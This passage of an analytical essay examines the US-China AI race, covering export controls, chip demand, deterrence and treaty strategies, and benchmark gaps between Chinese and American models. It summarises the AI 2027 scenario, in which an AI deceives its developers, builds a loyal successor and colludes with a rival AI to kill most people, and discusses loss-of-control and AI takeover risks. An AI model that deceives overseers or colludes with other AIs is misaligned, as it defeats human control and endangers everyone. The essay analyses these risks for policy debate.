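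Lin and Heim argue that a better rule would have limited DeepSeek to the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. On 2,048 H20s, V3's main run would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. However, about 13,700 H20s could have finished it in 54 days if they worked together equally well, and SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had 30,000. Tighter controls would have made V3 slower or more expensive to develop, but might not have prevented it.

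Amodei, who heads a company that competes with DeepSeek, replied that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive probably in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but were unlikely to hide $100 billion. If China could get millions of chips, he foresaw a bipolar world in which China might take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems would help to build better ones. This version of the race argument depends on the compute premise.

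Amodei predicted that the difference in computing power would grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. Without such a prediction, the claim that controls need more time could excuse almost any failure. An early sign of a shortage came when DeepSeek stopped accepting new users during a surge in demand. The company blamed cyberattacks, while Allen thinks it more likely had too few chips to serve everyone. He doesn't have direct evidence for this, but running a model for millions of people takes a lot of computing power, however little it cost to train.

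Based on the evidence from early 2025, the controls had come late and had many gaps, so DeepSeek's success did not show whether well-enforced controls would work.

### Do cheaper models need fewer chips?

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares seem to have reasoned that if a good model needs fewer chips, Nvidia will sell fewer. That follows only if people want a fixed amount of AI. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made engines worth using in more places. Many people, including Allen, applied the same argument to chips after DeepSeek's releases.

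Whether it holds depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call elasticity. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *k*, prices fall in proportion, and the elasticity is ε. Then

amount of AI used grows by *k*^ε

number of chips needed changes by *k*^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity | AI used after a fourfold gain in efficiency | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | half as many |
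| 1 | 4 times as much | the same |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | twice as many |

So the Jevons argument holds only if elasticity is above 1, which isn't always the case. More efficient light bulbs, for example, might not lead people to light their homes much more brightly. For AI, Allen points to the history of computing, in which efficiency rose more than a billionfold over seven decades while the number of chips grew hugely.

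Demand for chips could also rise if companies put their savings into training smarter models, as Amodei expects. This could happen even if nobody used the existing models more.

A third reason is that reasoning models such as R1 use more compute for each answer, because they can work through thousands of tokens before replying. In training, DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per answer at first, and later 65,536. Lin and Heim put the cost of using R1 at 4% of o1's, but caution that DeepSeek's profit margins may have been thin, so the low price does not prove that R1 was equally cheap to run.

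Early evidence suggested that the investors who sold were wrong. CSIS reports that after DeepSeek's releases, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2024. Companies plan such spending long in advance, so this mainly shows that DeepSeek had not made them cancel it. The rise in Amazon's rental prices for H100s is more direct evidence for the Jevons paradox, because many customers wanted the chips to run DeepSeek's models, though part of that demand may have been curiosity. OpenAI also had to limit the use of GPT-4.5 because it did not have enough chips.

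Spending on data centres and Nvidia's revenue have kept growing into 2026. So far, the prediction that cheap models would reduce total demand for chips has been wrong. The growth doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra demand, because AI was also getting better, and people would have bought more of it even at the old prices. Either way, chips remain scarce and valuable, which is bad for a country that can't buy enough of them.

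DeepSeek published nearly all its methods, which may have helped its American rivals more than its Chinese ones, because companies with much larger clusters could apply them straight away. But those companies could not stop others from using the same methods to follow them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that several developers would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply.

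## 2025: strategies for a race, and arguments against running it

By 2025 the claim that the first to reach superintelligence wins had become a starting point for strategy papers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. The paper finds that supporters of this doctrine and people who fear AI will cause human extinction largely agree on how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. The two groups disagree about whether developers could control such an AI, and anyone who wants to win the race has to believe that developers could.

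A government that accepts the doctrine's premise might hurry to build superintelligence first, sabotage its rivals, or try to agree with them that nobody will build it. Between December 2024 and the end of 2025, writers who accepted the premise argued for each of these strategies.

### What Washington meant by winning

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the Plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In the Plan, winning means having the largest AI ecosystem, because the country that has it will set the standards others use and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is a race for the widest use of AI, and superintelligence is not its stated goal.

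The measures fit this aim. The Plan tells federal agencies to remove rules that slow AI companies and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. It calls for faster permits for data centres and chip factories, exports of complete American chip and software packages to allies, and more American open-weight models. Against China, it proposes stricter enforcement of the export controls, including ways to check where a chip is. It also includes some safety work, such as research on controlling models and government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

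The Plan uses the language of the race argument without its central premise, that the first superintelligence would rule the world. The administration encourages companies to publish their models' weights, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed that premise. It has since let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The language still matters because the administration cites the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate.

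### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, takes the premise much more seriously. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has handed most of its research to AI systems by autumn 2027. China, which has merged its AI companies into a national effort and stolen the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model, is about two months behind. OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them and has goals of its own. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using it.

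The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because a pause might let China overtake. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it, the American and Chinese systems make a deal, and they kill nearly everyone by about 2030. In the other, the committee restricts the system, and researchers use the time to build models whose reasoning people can read. Two months would not have been enough for this, so the American government makes the other leading American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

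The committee decides not to stop because the lead is narrow, but the lead is also too short to make up for the time lost by stopping. In the happier ending, OpenBrain makes up that time with chips, so this ending depends on the compute premise and would be less plausible if China could match OpenBrain with far fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing one. The writers chose the length of the lead and decided that the safety research would succeed, so the scenario isn't evidence that events would go either way. It does show that someone can believe in the advantage premise and still think that racing is the fatal choice.

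### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence could give one country dominance, and infer that its rivals would not wait for that to happen. If the leading country lost control of its system, everybody would be in danger, and if it kept control, it would have power over everybody else. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project before it is finished, whichever outcome they expect.

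They have several ways to do so. A government can begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil training runs without revealing itself. It can then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that such sabotage is fairly easy, and that governments that know this will not bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

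They want governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities, so that accidents and misunderstandings don't start a war. Governments would also need to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services, perhaps through inspections.

Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply. The United States and China would still compete in nearly everything, but neither would try to build superintelligence alone.

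Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose the Manhattan Project for AI that the US-China Commission had recommended. China could see the enormous data centres such a project would need, and would have strong reason to attack them. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

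Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack. AI development has no equally clear line. The most natural one is the point at which AI systems do AI research without people, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, but research is automated by degrees. A government would have to decide whether to strike when AI systems do half of a rival's research, or 90%, and would have to work out that share from outside the project.

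Progress can also be hard to see. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium that governments would enforce with airstrikes if necessary. Both require outsiders to detect dangerous progress in time to stop it. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not an improved training method, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies to find out about such methods. Spying might often work, since a frontier project involves thousands of people, but a mistake could be disastrous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing missiles at a building because it wrongly believes its rival is training a superintelligence there.

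A threatened country could put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that this would take years and divert money from chips, while leaving the project open to insiders and hackers. Rivals could also sabotage the construction. This is a good answer for a single huge complex, but not for many small ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better methods and hardware will eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without big data centres. If they are right, sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

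Cheap models make this problem more pressing. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, the same trend would cut that to about 4,400 in three years, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The leader will still need enormous clusters to stay ahead, but a saboteur has to stop every rival from reaching a fixed level, which gets harder each year as that level takes less compute to reach. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue or how much compute superintelligence requires, so these figures only illustrate how quickly sabotage could stop working.

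Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries at war have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage with cyberattacks, and that a leading project could use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its network. If better security made hacking and covert sabotage ineffective, the only remaining danger would be a missile attack.

In September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI project endangered their survival, and that the right measures could make this impulse stabilising. On this view, even a flawed system of deterrence is better than sabotage without rules. This is a reasonable case for discussing red lines and keeping data centres away from cities.

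But the argument depends on a forecast of how governments will behave. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates it as the claim that countries *will* forcibly prevent their rivals from racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. They expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that visible signs of an intelligence explosion might change minds. Deterrence also requires the leading country to expect an attack. If its government thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, or thinks its rival believes that, it has no reason to hold back.

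### The Manhattan Trap

The prospect of attack can also be a reason not to start a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, published in December 2024, three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that anyone who accepts the premises of the race argument should reject its conclusion. They assume, without defending these assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that racing would then endanger a country in three ways, even if it is ahead.

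The most immediate danger is war. A system that could disarm a nuclear power would threaten that country's existence, so it might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. It might hope to keep the war limited by using hackers or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

- China might not understand what is at stake, but then America has no rival to beat.
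- America might hide the project, but it would be difficult to conceal the energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might expect to win, but that requires a very close race, in which America has no lead to spend on safety.

Spying does not solve the problem, because America gains no lasting lead if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

This argument convincingly explains governments' motives but is weaker on what they would do, for the reasons Rendall and colleagues give. Governments have often thought a development dangerous but tolerated it because war looked worse. Still, even a small chance of war between nuclear powers is a serious risk, and Aschenbrenner's plan to secure a lead first and offer China a deal later makes that risk hard to avoid.

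The next danger is loss of control, which Katzke and Futerman argue the advantage premise makes both worse and more probable, though they do not estimate how likely it is. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very suddenly, since rivals would catch up or intervene if progress were gradual. Researchers would then have little time to find out whether their control methods still worked. Supporters of a race, who most need control to be easy, are therefore assuming conditions that would make it as hard as possible, unless they can show that control methods will improve just as suddenly, for instance because AI systems do the safety research too.

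The remaining danger is within America. Whoever controls the system, whether a company, a project leader or a part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as America would have over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, and that a fast and secret project would leave no time to design safeguards. This undermines the hope that an American victory would protect democracy. It is not evidence that a Chinese victory would be any better, so on its own it is a reason to prefer that nobody wins.

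### Two ways to describe the choice

Supporters of racing can accept all these dangers and still argue that America has no choice, because China will race whatever America does. Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent it with the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
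|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back is worth little, because each country gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure the other will keep its own.

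Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race change the order of the payoffs and turn the race into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A gets 10 by holding back if B does the same, and only 2 by racing alone. A still prefers to race if B does. If both countries hold back, or both race, neither gains by changing its choice alone. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

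If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when

10*q* > 1 + *q*, or *q* > 1/9

With these payoffs, A needs to be only about 11% confident that B will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman therefore say that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by defecting even if it were certain that B would cooperate.

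The payoff numbers are invented, but their order matters, because a trust dilemma exists only if each government prefers a world where nobody has superintelligence to one where it alone does. That preference is plausible for a government that thinks it might lose control or start a war. A government that is confident of controlling its system, or wants dominance for its own sake, would rank winning alone first, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule out the desire for dominance by assuming that governments mainly want to survive. Many American supporters of the race would accept that assumption about the United States but reject it for China.

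*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how strongly a country's confidence that it can control superintelligence affects its decision to build it. In the example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it builds, accepting the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. An agreement would have to push the risk from China below 10% to change this decision. If American officials thought they had only a 1% chance of losing control, the agreement would have to push the risk from China below 1%.

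Inspections have a drawback too, because they can expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who regard this as the main reason that arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that they weaken the country they visit. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could not strike this balance for AI in general, because armies and ordinary firms use the same systems. They are more hopeful about a ban limited to superintelligence, since building it would require the largest data centres, which countries can already watch from outside. They concede that an agreement would be harder to check if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. Cheap models therefore weaken inspections for the same reason that they weaken sabotage.

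### The case that racing is against a country's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI at least as good as the best people in every cognitive field. They begin with what could go wrong. AI systems might seize power, or a small group might use obedient ones to do so. A rival might start a preventive war. Repeated disruptions might make societies collapse, or people might hand over so much to AI systems that they could no longer take it back. Making AI systems do what their owners intend would remove only the danger of a takeover by disobedient systems.

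If there were five independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23%. Completely solving one would reduce it to about 19%. The percentages are made up, and the dangers may not be independent, but the example shows why solving the technical problem of controlling AI might leave most of the risk in place. Reducing the other dangers requires laws and agreements, which governments can't produce much faster just because AI has improved.

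Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute a common defence of racing, which is that slower AI progress would also slow safety research because researchers need the most advanced models to study. They reply that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and such tests are of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails. And if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level before stronger ones replace them. AI systems might do enough safety research to make up for this, but in a race their owners would be tempted to use them to build stronger models instead.

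They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, partly because rivals can steal or distil the leader's models. They use all these points to revise the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. If both countries race, each gets 1 instead of 2, and a country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is technically true but doesn't help much, because holding back is still never better than racing. If the other country holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the other country races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

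The trust dilemma appears only when the paper's last revision of the payoffs raises the one for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The paper justifies this increase by the benefits that cooperation and deterrence could bring. A country should then hold back if it thinks the probability *q* that the other will hold back is greater than 1/3, since 5*q* then exceeds 3*q* + (1 − *q*). But the higher payoff already assumes that restraint would lead to useful cooperation, which a sceptic would dispute.

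They mention only in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, a point that would make their case stronger. If so, a country could do worse when both race than when it loses to its rival, and holding back would then be at least as good as racing, whatever the other country did. This depends on how likely a race is to end in extinction, and experts disagree widely about that.

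Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the US races, it could persuade China to race too. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and they consider such certainty unrealistic. Their case for restraint is therefore much stronger if China is not yet racing.

### What China is trying to do

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and profit from the policies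 they recommend.

Beijing's policies mostly concern the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council announced an "AI Plus" programme to spread the technology through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND found in *Full Stack* (2025) that the state supports every layer of the industry, from chips and data centres to applications, and wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government can pursue all of this for growth and independence from American suppliers.

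However, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said that its goal is artificial general intelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, also a Chinese company, called artificial general intelligence his company's primary objective in early 2025, and that September he described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Amadori and colleagues accordingly list Alibaba, along with Meta, among the established companies trying to build superintelligence.

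This is good evidence that some Chinese developers have the same ambition as American ones, but weaker evidence of a national race. Alibaba sells computing services and benefits from excitement about AI. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which would be strange if it expected a secret lead to determine who dominates the world.

The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan are consistent with both a race for superintelligence and a focus on applying AI. They call for China to take the lead in AI applications, to use AI to change how scientists work, and to take "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several key technologies, including chips. China would need those chips both to race for superintelligence and to run AI in its factories and hospitals without depending on Nvidia.

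Public evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme, but China would also find it hard to hide the large data centres that Katzke and Futerman think America could not hide. Most likely, the Chinese state is racing to adopt AI and to free itself from foreign chips, while some Chinese companies pursue superintelligence with their own money. The rival premise is therefore doubtful as a description of the Chinese government in 2025. It is still useful as a warning, because a government can change its goals much faster than it can build an industry, and China has been building the industry. If the government decided to race to superintelligence, its starting position would depend on how far behind Chinese companies were and how many chips they had.

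## 2025 to 2026: how far behind Chinese models are, and what they cost

Since R1, independent tests have usually put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Claims that the gap has nearly closed tend to appear just after a strong Chinese release, when the gap is smallest. They also often rely on public tests, especially of coding, where Chinese models do well.

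### How the gap moves between releases

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats a benchmark like an exam. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that were not run on exactly the same tests.

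R1 scored 139.3 on this index. The models below all come from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The 2025 scores are from an earlier edition of the index, and the score for Kimi K3 is a preliminary calculation by scaling01.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Best American score at the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.4 | 147.4 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | 150.3 | 5.3 |
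| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 157.7 | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | about 160 | about 4.5 |

Kimi K2 did not raise the top Chinese score on this index, because DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 had already scored 141.8. Since then, both Chinese and American models have improved quickly.

The table shows the gap on the day of each Chinese release, which makes Chinese models look closer than they are between releases. Kimi K2.5 was 6 points behind in January 2026, but by 5 March OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had widened the gap to 9.5. Kimi K2.6 narrowed it to 6.1 on 20 April, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to almost 8.

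Epoch AI's best-known figure puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind US models from 2023 to late 2025. That average counts every day, including the weeks just before the next Chinese release. The gap ranged from four months to fourteen, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. A newer Epoch figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and 8 points. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two figures measure much the same gap in different periods.

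A small change in a model's score can greatly change its estimated gap in months. Epoch first scored DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, at 144.6 and later revised the score to 146.5. The seven-month average is calculated by treating scores within one point as equal. Under that rule, the revision cuts the model's gap on release day from seven and a half months to less than four. The uncertainty range around the revised score is about nine points wide.

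### DeepSeek V4 and the private tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models on its own servers. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI uses a simpler version of Epoch's approach that gives each task a difficulty but no slope. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

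| Test | Who can see the questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Anyone | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Anyone | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Anyone | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI only | 44% | 60% | 78% |

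V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the science questions but fell well behind it on the two tests with restricted questions. This may be partly because developers prepare their models for public tests, but that can't be the only reason, since V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. Hard tests also separate models better than tests on which every model scores above 90%.

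Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes preparing for benchmarks as standard practice across the industry, not only in China, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. This distorts the comparison between Chinese and American models only if Chinese companies do more of it, or if their models are less capable outside the tested subjects. According to Interconnects, GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in August 2026, probably has a narrower range of abilities than the best American models.

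CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. But it committed to the tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI's next evaluation found a smaller gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, then four months old. On PortBench, though, it scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro and far below Opus 4.8's 61%.

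### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 did more than any Chinese model since R1 to convince people that China had caught up. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and scaling01 calls it by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, and makes some of the models he was describing.

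Much of the excitement came from Kimi K3 ranking third in the world on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. scaling01 converted the scores into time and found that, in the same week, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

Estimates of the gap differ because the indexes measure different things. Agent tasks and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 considers that index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. Kimi K3 was strong in those areas but weak in advanced mathematics, where it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks included no test of hacking, biology or serious mathematics.

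The hacking tests came a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

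Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By this measure, China is slowly catching up. Despite this lag, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can already attack small, poorly defended companies on its own.

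By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Why the estimates disagree

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| ECI, Chinese and American models, average from 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months |
| ECI, open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
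| UK AISI, open-weight models on hacking tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Estimated ECI, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

The choice of tests explains why the Artificial Analysis figure is so low. Estimates also differ because they measure the gap from different dates. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and no American model clearly beat it until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 that November. A Chinese model equal to GPT-5 in late April 2026 was therefore more than eight months behind measured from GPT-5's release, but about five months behind measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5 and counted eight months. Epoch measures from the later date, so it could agree with CAISI about how good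 V4 Pro is and still publish a different gap.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, use a third method. They divide the history of language models into three periods, each beginning with an American breakthrough model, and measure how long open-weight models took to match it. Matching OpenAI's first reasoning model took 8.5 months, and matching Opus 4.5, which began the current period of AI agents, took 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period.

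That trend rests on just three periods, and each ends when the follower matches an old model. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Faster copying still matters because Kokotajlo's argument about keeping a lead depended on how quickly discoveries spread. But Cloutier and colleagues warn about their own scores, on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5, because they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

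All these measures compare models by release date. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, 114 days passed before the public got Fable 5, a related model. scaling01 suspects that the apparent catch-up of July 2026 happened mostly because American companies were holding back their best systems. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training than American companies do, the true American lead is longer than measured, possibly by months. But delays can't explain why open-weight models catch up faster now than in 2023, because American companies waited even longer then.

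### Has the gap widened to nine months?

On 5 October 2026, Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the American lead at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the gap could widen to nine months.

Lea's figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. Only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese. The percentage gap between two scores doesn't measure how long DeepSeek would need to catch up, because gaining the last two points might take a week or a year. The gap also depends heavily on the benchmark. A Stanford report from earlier in 2026 had put Anthropic's best model only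 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's, when Lea was measuring 15% or 9%.

The nine-month figure is weaker still, because Tom's Hardware does not name a source for it. The article starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It then forecasts that stricter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation will slow Chinese companies down, which may turn out to be right.

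Some of the evidence in the article does suggest a wider gap. It cites Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The gap grows by a month for every month without a better Chinese model, so a gap of six to seven months in late September would be eight to nine by late November. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have narrowed the gap.

August and November scores on the Artificial Analysis index can't be directly compared, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. In August the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 63, a gap of 3 points. In November Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18. Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often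 a model makes things up. The new tests and better American models probably both contributed to the wider gap.

So the gap probably did widen in late 2026, but nobody has shown that it reached nine months. Even nine months would be only slightly more than the eight CAISI found for V4 Pro in April.

### What the models cost

Chinese models are cheap, but so are some American ones. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI gave seven models the same instructions for building the website of an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, apart from occasional mistakes in the design. El Financiero, which published the article in Spanish, lists these costs:

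| Model | Developer | Cost of the website |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $48.99 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $11.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $4.35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba | $4.08 |

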